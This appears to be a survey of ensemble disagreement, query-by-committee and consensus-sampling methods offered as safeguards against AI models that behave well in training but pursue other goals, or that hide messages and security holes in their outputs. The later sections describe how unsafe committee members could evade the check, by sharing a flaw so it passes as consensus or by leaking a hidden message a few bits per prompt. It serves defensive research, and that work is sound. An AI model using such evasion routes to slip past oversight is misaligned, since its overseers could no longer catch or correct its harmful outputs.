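# Ensemble disagreement and query by committee as practical substitutes for Bayesian mixture guarantees

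## Mixture guarantees and the neural committees proposed in their place

Query by committee is a machine learning technique in which several predictors answer the same question and the system consults a person or another trusted source when their answers differ too much. Ensemble disagreement, the measure that triggers the request, is how far apart the members' predictions are on one input. The idealized counterpart in Bayesian statistics is a learner that keeps every explanation of the data it counts as possible, weights each by its plausibility, and predicts with the weighted average. Mathematicians have proved limits on the total error of such a learner and, for a variant that can ask for help, on the harm a bad explanation can cause. The Bayesian calculation is far too large to carry out for the problems that neural networks handle, and engineers train networks by quite different methods.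 Several researchers have therefore suggested substituting committees of networks, or approximations to the Bayesian calculation that need less computation. Determining how much of the guarantee still holds for these substitutes requires both mathematics and experiments.

### What a mixture guarantees

A hypothesis here is a complete prediction rule that assigns a probability to each possible next observation, given everything observed so far. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) illustrates the idea with a coin and a deck of cards. The fair-coin hypothesis gives heads a probability of one half whatever has happened before, while the hypothesis that a deck is in a known order puts all its probability on a single card, a different one at each draw. Most of the difficulty arises because two hypotheses can agree on all the data so far and still disagree about what comes next.

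Before any data arrive, each hypothesis has a prior weight, and the weights sum to one. Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the probability that the hypothesis assigned to the data, then rescales the results into posterior weights that also sum to one. A Bayesian mixture averages the predictions of all the hypotheses using these posterior weights. Its guarantee requires realizability, which means that the set includes the true hypothesis with a prior weight above zero. Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, call this condition essential in general, but add that predictions are also good if some hypothesis in the set is close enough to the truth.

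Hutter (2006) gives the standard form of the guarantee in *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction*. Hutter measures the error of each prediction by relative entropy, the expected logarithm of the ratio between the true probability of what happens next and the predictor's probability for it. This error is zero only when the two distributions are the same. If the true hypothesis has prior weight w, the mixture's expected error, summed over every prediction it ever makes, is at most ln(1/w).

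With 1,024 hypotheses of equal prior weight, one of them true, w = 1/1024 and the bound is ln 1024, or about 6.9 nats (a nat is the unit that natural logarithms give, about 1.44 bits). This bound covers all predictions, however many are made, so over a million predictions the average is at most seven millionths of a nat each. In a simple case, every hypothesis predicts a definite yes or no, and each observation refutes half of the version space, the set of hypotheses that still fit everything seen. The mixture then gives the right answer a probability of one half ten times in a row, losing 0.69 nats each time, and makes no error afterwards, so its total loss exactly equals the bound.

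If the hypotheses instead fail one at a time, one per step, the mixture loses about a thousandth of a nat at the first failure and 0.69 nats at the last, when only two hypotheses are left. After 1,023 failures the total is again 6.9 nats. A predictor that follows only the most probable hypothesis can do far worse. If the ranking is unlucky, it always follows the hypothesis about to fail and errs 1,023 times. Poland and Hutter proved more generally that predicting with the most probable hypothesis still keeps the total error finite, but with bounds exponentially worse than the mixture's. They showed that these bounds are sharp even for very simple sets of hypotheses.

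The mixture's bound limits its total loss but not when that loss occurs. If 1,023 hypotheses match the truth for years and then all make the same mistake on the same day, the mixture gives the right answer a probability of 1/1024 that day. The bound of 6.9 nats permits this even on a day when the prediction matters most.

### A learner that asks

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, dealt with the timing problem by replacing the average with a minimum. Their learner imitates a demonstrator, such as a person, and keeps a posterior over models of how the demonstrator acts. At each step it ranks the models by posterior weight and keeps each model whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. It then gives each possible action the lowest probability that any kept model assigns to it. Where the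 kept models differ, these minima add up to less than one, and the learner uses the leftover probability to query the demonstrator, who then chooses the action. If one model gives "brake" 0.9 and "steer" 0.1, and another gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the learner brakes with probability 0.6, steers with probability 0.1 and queries the demonstrator with probability 0.3. As long as the true model is among those kept, the learner never takes an action on its own with a higher probability than the demonstrator would have. The true model is kept at every step with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior weight. The expected sum of the cubed query probabilities is finite, so queries become rare. These guarantees assume realizability, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda consider infeasible in many real settings.

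Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) returned to this learner in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, as a safeguard for systems that maximize a reward. In a new situation, an ordinary Bayesian imitator must leave some probability on actions the person would never take, because it lacks the data to exclude them. A reward-maximizer that stays close to the imitator can seek those actions out. Taking the minimum prevents this in theory, but nobody can run the learner at scale. The paper describes both the mixture and the asking learner as intractable, and leaves open how to approximate the learner.

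### The exchange of 2021

The imitation paper's first author announced it in February 2021 in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen 2021), a post on the Alignment Forum, where researchers discuss how to make AI systems do what their designers intend. Inner alignment is the problem that training may select a model that behaves well during training but pursues something else afterwards. Evan Hubinger, who coined the term, first objected that the paper assumed the problem away, because a trained network is not a Bayesian reasoner. He withdrew the objection after Rohin Shah, another researcher, pointed out that the Bayesian updating represented the training process, not the trained model. But Hubinger added that most of the danger lies in how gradient descent (the usual training procedure, which adjusts a network's weights in small steps to reduce its error) differs from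 Bayesian updating.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of learning and alignment, replied that the lack of good theory for deep learning is a separate and broader problem, and that heuristics could be used to apply the idea in the meantime. One was to evolve a population of networks and check how well they agree. Another was to measure confidence with a neural-network Gaussian process. A network with random weights becomes a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, as its width goes to infinity. Bayes' rule then reduces to matrix algebra, so one can compute a posterior and its uncertainty at each input. Elsewhere in the thread she suggested starting gradient descent from random initial conditions or adding noise to it. She also suggested testing each prediction directly by training a second model to give the opposite answer and comparing how easily the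 two models fit the data. She acknowledged that "we won't have formal guarantees that it will work."

Hubinger argued that if gradient descent resembles anything Bayesian, it resembles picking the single most probable hypothesis under a prior that favours simple ones. The imitator needs the several most probable hypotheses, which he thought would be hard to get from such a process. Kosoy answered that training runs from random starting points might supply something like them. Hubinger replied that models from the same basic training process are likely to be highly correlated, and cited evidence that large networks vary little between training runs and may vary less as they grow. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who was otherwise interested in the approach, similarly compared searching for a neural network to searching for the most probable hypothesis. He added that efficient algorithms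 usually run one hypothesis at a time, so running many would multiply the computation needed for every prediction. Kosoy thought that efficient algorithms could probably still consider several plausible hypotheses, but said she could only speculate about neural networks.

Sixteen years earlier, Poland and Hutter had already compared training a regularized neural network to selecting the single most probable hypothesis. If the comparison is right, the logarithmic bound no longer holds, even when the truth is in the set. But it is only a comparison, because gradient descent searches locally and may not find the most probable hypothesis. Ten runs produce ten networks without posterior weights, and nothing in the procedure ensures that these are the ten most probable hypotheses.

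Hubinger's remark about correlation is harder to assess by reasoning alone. Agreement between networks does no harm when they are all correct. It is a problem when their errors are correlated, meaning that several networks make mistakes on the same inputs more often than chance would predict. Low variation between runs on familiar data is weak evidence about such errors, especially after a distribution shift, when the inputs no longer resemble those in training. Committees had at least worked in practice before the exchange. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda mention a 2019 imitation learner by Menda and colleagues that was more robust because it left the decision to the demonstrator when an ensemble of imitators disagreed enough. That experiment used an environment that restarts after each episode, so a bad mistake could affect only one episode.

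### Ensembles, approximations and kinds of uncertainty

The simplest of Kosoy's suggestions is a deep ensemble, which consists of several networks trained on the same data that differ only in their random starting weights and the order in which they see the data. Another way to form a committee is to draw several networks from an approximate posterior, a distribution over a network's weights that is easy to compute or sample from and has been fitted to lie near the exact posterior. Variational Bayes, also on Kosoy's list, finds such a distribution by choosing a manageable family and picking the member closest to the exact posterior. The same questions arise for both kinds of committee.

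Active learning is the wider field of methods in which the learner chooses which inputs to have labelled. Most of that work aims to save labels. When each label costs money, a learner should ask about the inputs that will teach it most. The imitator instead asks to avoid acting badly. A method that saves labels can still fail to prevent bad actions, because a few confident mistakes shared by the committee members hardly affect average accuracy. Some systems also abstain when unsure, giving no output and asking no one.

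All these methods try to detect epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which hypothesis is true. Aleatoric uncertainty is the randomness that would remain even if the true hypothesis were known. A mixture's prediction alone does not distinguish the two. If a coin is known to be fair, every hypothesis gives heads a probability of one half, and so does the mixture. If the coin instead has either two heads or two tails, with equal weight on each hypothesis, the mixture still gives heads one half, but the hypotheses contradict each other and a single toss would show which is true. The rule of Cohen, Hutter and Nanda distinguishes these cases by taking the minimum probability that any hypothesis gives to each outcome. For the fair coin, the minima are one half and one half, which sum to one, so the learner does not ask. For the trick coin, both minima are zero, so it always asks. A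 single network's output of one half does not show which case applies, and Kosoy and Hubinger later disagreed at length about whether training can teach one network to abstain in the right places.

### Three conditions for a substitute

A committee can replace the models the imitator keeps only if three conditions hold, and evidence about neural committees is relevant to one or another of them.

**Coverage** requires at least one member to be right on the input in question. For the ideal learner, this follows from realizability and a small enough α. If α is a hundredth of w, the true model stays in the kept set forever with a probability of at least 99%. No comparable theorem covers five or ten runs of gradient descent. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues considered using an ensemble as a stand-in but hesitated to recommend it where a mistake could be catastrophic. They would first want a convincing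 case that its members reach every important mode of the posterior. A mode is a separate cluster of hypotheses that the data leave plausible, and ten networks from the same cluster provide little more coverage than one.

**Visible disagreement.** The measure of disagreement has to register whenever some member is wrong. Even with coverage, whether it does depends on the measure. Suppose nine of ten networks give a harmful action a probability of 0.99, and the tenth, which is correct, gives it 0.01. The average is 0.89, so a system that acts on the average goes ahead. Under the minimum rule, with one alternative action, the system asks with probability 0.98. But this sensitivity also lets one badly trained member trigger queries everywhere. Disagreement can also show without coverage, if all the members are wrong in different ways. The only case in which no measure helps is when they are all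 wrong in the same way, so the correlation that Hubinger raised matters more than the size of the committee.

**A manageable number of queries.** A learner that always queries is perfectly safe but useless. The proved bound for the imitator is very loose. With two possible actions, w = 1/1024 and α at a hundredth of that, the limit on the expected sum of cubed query probabilities is about 5 × 10¹⁹. The paper's toy example uses roughly half a million models of a travel agent who picks restaurants for three clients. Over twenty runs of 32,768 steps each, the learner averaged about 487 queries and never lost a client. The bound is therefore little help in predicting the number of queries in easy cases.

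In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano described a hard case with N hypotheses, only one of them correct, and N decisions. On all but one of the decisions, one bad hypothesis disagrees with all the others. On the remaining decision, all the bad hypotheses make the same catastrophic error and only the correct one disagrees. The learner can't tell these decisions apart, because each splits the hypotheses N − 1 to one, so it has to query every time. The number of queries therefore grows as 1/w, which is 1,024 in the earlier example, where the mixture's total error was 6.9 nats. Cohen accepted that no method could do better in such a case but found it far-fetched, since most wrong hypotheses would fail early and in large groups. Christiano replied that a hypothesis competent enough to be dangerous would err very rarely.

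Kosoy then sketched a rule that needs roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ queries if the harmful hypotheses have a total prior weight of at most ε and the true one has at least δ. With ε at 1/100 and δ at 1/1024, that is fewer than twenty. Christiano agreed with the count for a demonstrator who never acts at random, but he thought there was a significant chance that ε/δ is 2¹⁰⁰ or more. A committee of ten networks that drops each member caught in an error never needs that many queries, because it has only ten hypotheses to eliminate, but it covers far fewer hypotheses than a Bayesian mixture can.

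## Error and query bounds for a finite committee of predictors

A body of theorems limits how many errors a rule for combining the outputs of N predictors can make, or how many queries it can need, regardless of how the predictors were produced. The theorems therefore apply to ten networks from ten training runs, even though these have no prior or posterior weights. Most of the theorems hold for any sequence of inputs, including one that an adversary picks, so a distribution shift can't invalidate those, though it can make the predictors themselves worse.

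### When one member is always right

Suppose every question has a yes-or-no answer and one unknown member of the N-member committee is always right. The halving algorithm gives the majority answer of the members that have made no mistakes so far, then receives the true answer and drops every member that was wrong. Each time the majority errs, this removes at least half of the remaining members. The perfect member always stays, so the algorithm makes at most log2 N mistakes.

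Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, set a stricter standard, under which a learner may say "I don't know" and then see the true answer, but a single inaccurate prediction makes the whole run a failure. For a finite set of N hypotheses, one of which is perfect, they use a unanimity rule, which predicts only if all the hypotheses consistent with the answers so far agree, and queries otherwise. The perfect hypothesis is never eliminated, so any answer the remaining hypotheses all share is right. Each query follows a disagreement, so the true answer eliminates at least one hypothesis. The learner therefore makes at most N − 1 queries and never errs.

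Their example is a bar where one patron starts a fight whenever he is present, unless a certain other patron is there to keep the peace. With ten patrons there are 1,024 possible groups but only 90 ways to assign the two roles. The owner needs at most 89 queries to predict every evening correctly.

With N = 8, the halving algorithm can make three mistakes if the committee splits four to four, then two to two, then one to one, and the learner picks the wrong side each time. The unanimity rule can need seven queries if exactly one member is wrong at each disagreement. These worst cases come from different sequences of inputs. The unanimity rule makes only three queries on the even splits, and the halving algorithm makes no mistake on the lopsided ones until two members are left.

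The bound on queries grows much faster than the bound on mistakes. Going from eight members to eight million raises the limit on mistakes from three to 22 and the limit on queries from seven to almost eight million. A learner can therefore use a very large set of hypotheses if it only has to keep its errors few, but perhaps not if it must never err.

### Trading mistakes for queries

Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, in *Trading off Mistakes and Don’t-Know Predictions*, studied what happens between these extremes. They begin with a problem that is easy unless mistakes are forbidden. Under each hypothesis, the answer is yes for exactly one string of binary digits and no for all others. A learner that always predicts no will err once, and that error identifies the true hypothesis. With ten digits there are 1,024 strings, and a learner that is not allowed any mistakes can need 1,023 queries.

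In general, allowing one mistake reduces the number of queries needed. Under the simplest rule, the learner considers only the hypotheses consistent with the labels so far. It predicts with the majority if the minority has fewer than √N members, and otherwise it queries. Each query removes at least √N hypotheses, so the learner makes at most √N queries before its first mistake. If it makes a mistake, the minority was right, so fewer than √N hypotheses remain. The learner can then finish under the unanimity rule, querying whenever the remaining hypotheses disagree. The total is at most 2√N queries, and adjusting the threshold along the way lowers this to about √(2N). With N = 8, the threshold is 2.8, so the learner queries when three or four members dissent. It then makes at most one mistake and two queries.

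If the learner may make k mistakes, the limit is (k + 1)N^(1/(k+1)) queries. For a million hypotheses the trade-off looks like this:

| Mistakes allowed | Most queries needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
| 1 | about 1,414 |
| 2 | 300 |
| 5 | 60 |
| 19 | 0 |

Allowing a first mistake saves far more queries than allowing any later one, but the theorem, like the mixture's bound, doesn't restrict when that mistake happens. With a million hypotheses, the simplest rule overrides up to 999 hypotheses that disagree, and an adversary can arrange for the perfect one to be among them when a mistake would do the most harm. Only the top row of the table, which allows no mistakes, is safe against the harm that the asking imitator was meant to prevent.

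Sayedi and colleagues also assume that the learner sees the true answer after every round, whether or not it queried. Otherwise it wouldn't know when it had made its one allowed mistake. Their general rule requires counting hypotheses, which is impractical for the huge sets that theorists study but trivial for a committee of ten.

### When every member sometimes errs

If no member is perfect, eliminating members after one error can remove even the best one. That member might make only ten errors in a million rounds, but it would leave the committee after the first. *On-Line Algorithms in Machine Learning*, a 1998 survey by Blum, presents the standard solution, Littlestone and Warmuth's weighted majority algorithm. Every member starts with weight 1. In each round, the learner gives the answer with more total weight, then halves the weight of each member that was wrong.

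The proof follows the total weight, which starts at N. When the learner errs, at least half of the weight was on the wrong side, and halving it removes at least a quarter of the total. After M errors the total is therefore at most N(3/4)^M. The best member, which has erred m times, still has weight (1/2)^m, and the total can't be smaller than that. Combining the two gives

M ≤ (m + log2 N) / log2(4/3) ≈ 2.41(m + log2 N).

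For a committee of eight whose best member makes ten errors, the limit is 2.41 × 13, or 31 errors. If the best member makes no errors, the limit is seven, compared with three for the halving algorithm.

Most of the 31 comes from the factor of 2.41 on the best member's errors. An adversary can keep slightly more than half of the weight on the wrong side, which makes the learner err while its weights barely separate good members from bad. If the learner instead follows a member chosen at random, with probability proportional to its weight, it is right about half the time in such rounds. Blum shows that the expected number of errors is then at most 1.39m + 2 ln N, which is 18 in the example. Milder penalties bring the factor on m arbitrarily close to 1 but make the second term larger.

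The unanimity rule can't be repaired this way. Its proof relies on the perfect member to guarantee that an answer shared by all the survivors is right. Without that member, all eight can give the same wrong answer. The learner then makes no query and doesn't see the true answer, so it keeps all eight members and repeats the mistake whenever the input returns. Li and colleagues allow for this in their definition, which requires the limit on queries to hold even if the true rule is outside the set, but doesn't require the predictions to be accurate in that case. Their algorithm detects that the true rule is missing only once its queries have refuted every hypothesis in the set.

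The benefit of a committee depends on how much its members' errors overlap. Suppose each of eight members errs on 1% of inputs. If the errors are independent, all eight err together on one input in 10¹⁶. If they all err on the same 1%, the committee is no more accurate than a single member and never queries. The weighted majority bound is the same for both committees, so we have to measure the overlap to learn which one a set of trained networks resembles.

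Random answers increase the number of queries needed, even when the set contains the true hypothesis, because one surprising answer no longer rules out a probabilistic hypothesis. To estimate the bias of a single coin to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, the method of Li and colleagues needs 738 queries.

### Learning from fewer labels

Weighted majority needs the true answer after every round, which is a lot of work if a person has to supply it. In label-efficient prediction, a variant that Helmbold and Panizza proposed, the learner sees an answer only if it asks, and it may ask only a limited number of times. Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz (2004), in *Minimizing Regret with Label Efficient Prediction*, determined the best possible results for a fixed number of requests. The learner predicts before it asks, so the answer can improve later predictions but cannot prevent an error in the current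 round. The asking imitator's query, by contrast, replaces its own action.

Results of this kind limit regret, the number of errors the learner makes beyond those of the best member. The basic method requests the true label with a fixed probability q in each round. When it gets a label, it counts each member's error 1/q times, so that the estimated totals are right on average. Karimi, Gürel and colleagues (2020), in *Online Active Model Selection for Pre-trained Classifiers*, give the bound as √(2T ln N / q) for N members over T rounds. For eight members and a million rounds, regret is at most 2,039 if the learner always requests the label and 6,449 if it does so one time in ten. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved that on the order of (ln T)(ln ln T)² requests are enough if average regret only has to shrink towards zero eventually. Leaving out the constant, that is about 95 requests in a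 million rounds.

Querying with a fixed probability ignores whether the members disagree, but this is no disadvantage in the worst case. Castro, Hellström and van Erven (2023) point out in *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* that the optimal worst-case strategy amounts to flipping a coin to decide whether to query, whatever has happened before. In the worst case, keeping regret near √T also takes a number of labels proportional to T, whichever method chooses them, so querying on disagreement can save labels only on easier sequences.

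Castro and colleagues looked for the lowest query probability that keeps the usual error bound. With a perfect member, it is 1/log2(1/s), where s is the minority's share of the surviving members. A committee of eight always queries when it splits four to four, half the time at six to two, and a third of the time at seven to one, and the expected number of mistakes is still at most log2 N. Without a perfect member, the probability is close to 4x(1 − x), where x is the share of the weight behind one answer. If members with 1% of the weight disagree with the rest, the learner queries about one time in 25. This is sensible for saving labels, but it gives little protection if those members are the only ones that correctly predict a danger.

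When one member is better than every other by a margin Δ in each round, the number of labels falls to roughly √T/Δ². This formula leaves out large constants, and for eight members, a million rounds and a lead of ten percentage points, the full bound is more than twelve million labels, which is uninformative. In the simulations, however, with 225 simple threshold rules as members and 50,000 rounds, the committee used far fewer labels than a learner that saw every label, and its regret was only slightly higher.

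Karimi and colleagues applied similar ideas to already trained classifiers, the case closest to a committee of networks. Their method, Model Picker, draws one classifier with probability proportional to its weight and uses its prediction. It then computes the variance of the classifiers' errors for each possible true label, and requests the true label with probability equal to the largest of these variances, subject to a small minimum. For two classes this probability is x(1 − x), a quarter of the one Castro and colleagues use, and the bound on regret is four times as large. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, Model Picker needed labels for 13% of the images to identify the best of 102 classifiers with 90% confidence. Competing methods needed up to 2.5 times as many labels to reach the same accuracy.

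When all the classifiers agree, Model Picker never queries the label. If they are all wrong, the learner and the best classifier make the same mistake, so the round adds nothing to regret, however harmful the mistake is. Karimi and colleagues delete such rounds at the start of the proof and also leave them out when they count the best classifier's mistakes in the bound on queries.

The best classifier may also differ from one input to the next, especially after a distribution shift. In *Cost-Effective Online Contextual Model Selection*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2022) learned which classifier to trust for each kind of input instead of assuming a single best one. On CIFAR10, a set of small images in ten classes, they matched the accuracy of the strongest competing method with less than 10% of its labelling effort. Their method helps only on inputs that at least one classifier in the pool gets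 right.

Queries can reduce regret more when they are answered before the learner acts. *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (2024) studies queries that reveal the best action in time for the learner to take it. If the learner gets feedback only when it queries, and has 100,000 queries for a million rounds and eight actions, the theorem limits regret to about 416. The bound above, for the same number of labels arriving after the prediction, was 6,449. On a query round the learner does at least as well as the best member and sometimes better, which offsets errors in other rounds. The method still queries at random, so it too can fail to query in the one round that matters.

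### Kosoy's threshold rule

Kosoy's rule, from the comments on michaelcohen's post, also queries before acting, but when it queries depends on prior weight. There are two actions, 0 and 1, and every hypothesis makes definite predictions. The true hypothesis has a prior weight of at least δ, so the learner starts by discarding every hypothesis with less. The harmful hypotheses have a total prior weight of at most ε. At each step, p0 is the total prior weight of the hypotheses that fit every answer so far and predict 0, and p1 is the same for 1. The learner takes action 0 if p0 > p1 + ε or if p1 = 0, and action 1 if p1 > p0 + ε or if p0 = 0. Otherwise it queries.

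Michael Cohen explained in reply why this is safe. The harmful hypotheses can shift the balance by at most ε, so an action that leads by more than ε would also lead under the harmless hypotheses alone. Kosoy assumes that any action that leads under those hypotheses is safe.

The query bound comes from counting queries in two phases. The learner queries only when the weights of the two sides are within ε of each other, so while the surviving weight is much larger than ε, each answer removes about half of it. After roughly log2(1/ε) queries, the surviving weight has fallen to about ε. Each later query removes at least one hypothesis, which weighs at least δ, so about ε/δ more queries are enough.

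Consider eight hypotheses of equal weight, at most b of them harmful. Kosoy's rule is to act when the majority leads by more than b votes or the vote is unanimous. With b = 1, the learner queries only on ties and near-ties, at most three times. With b = 3, it can need five queries. With b = 7, it acts only when all surviving hypotheses agree and can need seven queries, as under the unanimity rule. Christiano's hard case, in which every hypothesis but one is bad, is the b = 7 case. The rule saves queries only to the extent that most of the weight is known to be harmless.

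The need for that knowledge is the main obstacle to using the rule on trained networks. Kosoy acknowledged that ε and δ are hard to determine, and wanted a formal justification for the assumption that harmless hypotheses are safe in any combination. For ten networks with equal weights, setting δ to one tenth assumes that one of them is right everywhere. The extension to people who sometimes act at random is also unproved. Christiano expected the count to grow as (ε/δ)², which is about 105 when ε is 1/100 and δ is 1/1024. Cohen was less sure that the simple case would carry over, because probabilities that shrink towards zero can still add up to an infinite total. Christiano also listed as an open problem whether it is safe to wait for an answer, since many systems might stop and defer at the same moment.

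### The best member's own errors

Each of these bounds either assumes that some member is right or compares the learner with the best member. Blum states that no absolute level of accuracy can be guaranteed without assumptions about the quality or independence of the members. Suppose the best of eight networks errs on 30% of a million inputs after a distribution shift. A learner that sees every label could then make 302,039 errors and still satisfy the regret bound of 2,039.

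A Bayesian mixture of the same eight networks also has a guarantee only relative to the best network. With equal prior weights, it gives any sequence of observations at least one eighth of the probability that the best network gives it. Its total logarithmic loss therefore exceeds that network's by at most ln 8, or about 2.1 nats, however large that network's loss is. Realizability would make the guarantee absolute, but a set of eight networks is unlikely to satisfy it. Enlarging a committee adds little to the logarithm in the error bounds, but it reduces the best member's errors only if a new member is right more often than any existing one.

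## A guarantee for committees of generative models

The bounds for label predictors assume that each question has one right answer, which the learner can eventually see. A model that writes text, code or images has many acceptable outputs, and two good models rarely produce the same one, so counting votes helps little. Harm in an output may also be invisible. In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, a talk on joint work with the cryptographers Yael Tauman Kalai and Or Zamir, Adam Kalai (2025) gave two examples: a program with a hidden security hole, and a picture of a cat with a secret message encoded in it. Hiding messages this way is called steganography, and no inspector can reliably detect every case of it.

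A committee of generative models has one advantage over a human inspector, because each model can compute how likely it would have been to produce a particular output. Consensus sampling, which three researchers published in November 2025, compares these probabilities across the committee and abstains when the models agree too little.

### Averages and minima

The plain average of k models gives every output at least 1/k of the probability that any one member gives it. This bound keeps the average's loss close to the best member's, but it also applies to harmful outputs. If one of three models always hides a message, the average hides one at least a third of the time. Posterior weights don't help against a model that behaves well until it gets the prompt on which it does harm.

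In *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) use the minimum instead, to stop models from reproducing copyrighted works in their training data. They train two models on separate halves of the data, so that each work appears in only one half, then take the smaller of the two probabilities for every output and rescale the results to sum to one. In their example, each model outputs its own memorized text half the time, and otherwise the two behave identically. The combined model never outputs either text. If the minima add up to Z before rescaling, the combined model is at most 1/Z times as likely to copy a work as the model that wasn't trained on it.

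The rescaling is dangerous when Z is small. Suppose one model outputs a passage with certainty and the other gives that passage a probability of one in a billion. The minimum is one in a billion for the passage and zero for everything else, so after rescaling the combined model outputs the passage every time. Aloni Cohen (2025) proved in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* that for some training procedures the method reproduces a training text word for word, even when the prompt contains only the text's ideas, which copyright doesn't protect.

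In a larger committee, a single member that gives zero probability to everything the others would produce makes every minimum zero. Consensus sampling therefore averages the s smallest probabilities instead of using only the smallest, and it abstains where Vyas and colleagues' method would rescale.

### The algorithm and the proof

The user chooses s, the number of models assumed to be safe, and R, the maximum number of attempts. In each attempt, the algorithm picks one of the k models at random, draws an output y from it, and computes the probability each model assigns to y. It accepts y with probability equal to the mean of the s smallest of these probabilities divided by the mean of all k. If it rejects y, it tries again, and after R rejections it abstains.

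To see why this limits risk, let m(y) be the mean of all k probabilities and σ(y) the mean of the s smallest. An attempt draws y with probability m(y) and accepts it with probability σ(y)/m(y), so it returns y with probability σ(y). For any set U of unsafe outputs, let σ(U) be the sum of σ(y) over U. One attempt returns something in U with probability σ(U), so R attempts do so with probability at most R·σ(U).

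Now take any group S of s models. Because σ(y) is the mean of the s smallest probabilities, it can't exceed the mean probability that the models in S give to y. Adding this up over U gives

Pr(output in U) ≤ R · (1/s) Σ pᵢ(U), summed over the models i in S.

This holds for every group of s models, including the safest group. The user doesn't need to know which models are in that group or what U contains.

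With s = 1 and R = 1, the algorithm returns each output with the lowest probability that any member gives it, and abstains with the remaining probability. If one member is safe, the algorithm is therefore no more likely than that member to return an unsafe output. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's imitator applies the same rule to the models it keeps, but queries instead of abstaining.

The factor R matters little if the harm is very rare under the safe models. If those models have a one-in-a-trillion chance of hiding a message, five attempts raise this to at most five in a trillion, whatever the other models do. The bound is useless for common harms. Kalai put the chance of tricking a current model into a harmful answer at perhaps 5%, so a factor of ten gives a bound of 50%.

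### A worked example

Take three models, two of them assumed safe, and five attempts. There are three possible outputs, of which u is unsafe.

| | a | b | u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Model 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Model 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Mean of all three | 0.367 | 0.3 | 0.333 |
| Mean of the two smallest | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Chance of acceptance if drawn | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0 |

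Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.25 + 0.2 = 0.45, which is *Z* for this committee. All five attempts fail with probability 0.55⁵, or about 5%. The algorithm returns *a* 53% of the time and *b* 42% of the time. It never returns *u*, which plain averaging returns a third of the time.

If Model 1 instead gave u a probability of 0.01, taken from a, the algorithm would return u about 1% of the time. The bound allows 2.5%, which is five times the average risk of the two safer models.

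If Model 2 instead shares Model 3's flaw and always produces u, the two smallest probabilities for u are 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.5, while those for a and b are all zero. The algorithm then returns u 97% of the time, which is worse than the 67% of plain averaging. In general, the method tolerates up to k − s unsafe members, and a flaw that more than k − s members share can pass as consensus. Setting s = 1 would prevent this, but the committee would then abstain every time, both in this case and in the original one.

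The three researchers proved that no other rule improves on this trade-off in the worst case. They measure a rule by the largest factor it can multiply the average risk of any group of s members by. For rules that never abstain, the lowest possible factor is 1/Z, or 2.22 in the original example. Consensus sampling abstains 5% of the time in that example, which lowers its factor to 2.11, and any rule with a lower factor must abstain more often. The proof assumes that any group of s members could be the safe one, so a user with good reason to trust a particular model might do better.

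### How much the safe models must overlap

The algorithm abstains with probability (1 − Z)ᴿ, so it is useful only if Z is not too small. The overlap of two models is the sum, over all outputs, of the smaller of their two probabilities. With k = 3 and s = 2, Z is at least half the overlap of the two safe models, regardless of how the third behaves. In the example, their overlap is 0.9 and Z is exactly half of that. If the overlap were only 0.2, the algorithm could abstain 59% of the time with five attempts. Getting this below 5% could take 29 attempts, and the bound would then allow 29 times the safe models' risk. Unlike the limit on risk, the limit on abstention requires a majority of safe models.

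For long texts the overlap may be extremely small, even between two harmless models. Suppose two models differ only in that one follows a punctuation habit 50% of the time and the other 60%. After a thousand independent choices, their overlap is below 1%. The three researchers acknowledge this problem and note that experiments on the copyright method found little overlap in long outputs even between models trained in the same way. They also point out that a good model tends to continue the conventions a text begins with, so small differences need not accumulate like this. Overlap should be easier to get when the answer is a yes or no, a chemical formula or a name. They also propose, among other designs, that large models supply short hints to a small trusted model that writes the answer, but they leave such designs to future work.

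### Two small experiments

The first experiment used strings of 64 binary digits. One safe source chose every digit with a fair coin, and the other used a coin that gave 1 with probability 0.52. The unsafe source was also random, except that it fixed between one and 16 secretly chosen digits to spell a message. As the bound predicts, over 20,000 trials per setting, consensus sampling suppressed long messages much more than short ones, and more attempts reduced abstention. Message length matters because a fair coin reproduces a 16-digit message only once in 65,536 tries, compared with half the time for a one-digit message.

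The second experiment used Janus-Pro-7B, an open image-generation model. For each of 30 prompts, two sources produced ordinary pictures, and a third hid a fictitious 20-digit credit card number in its picture. A decoder recovered the number from all 150 pictures that contained one. Averaging the sources would return such a picture a third of the time. Consensus sampling with s = 2 returned none in 30 trials, whether it had one, two, three or four attempts. It abstained in 37%, 23%, 10% and 0% of the trials respectively. With so few trials, the 95% confidence interval for the unsafe rate extends to 12%.

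The paper presents this experiment as a sanity check. Both ordinary sources were the same model, so their overlap was perfect and Z was one half. The theory then predicts abstention rates of 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6%, which the results fit. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about overlap between separately trained models, which is the hardest part of the problem.

### Repeated prompts

The guarantee applies to one prompt at a time, so risk can accumulate over many prompts. The researchers proved that the unsafe members can add at most log₂(R + 1) bits of information to one output beyond what the safe members reveal, or about 2.6 bits when R is 5. This is because the unsafe members can influence only which of R samples from the safe models is returned, or whether the committee abstains. A card number takes 67 bits, so they can't send it in one output, but the bound does not exclude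 sending it in pieces over 26 prompts.

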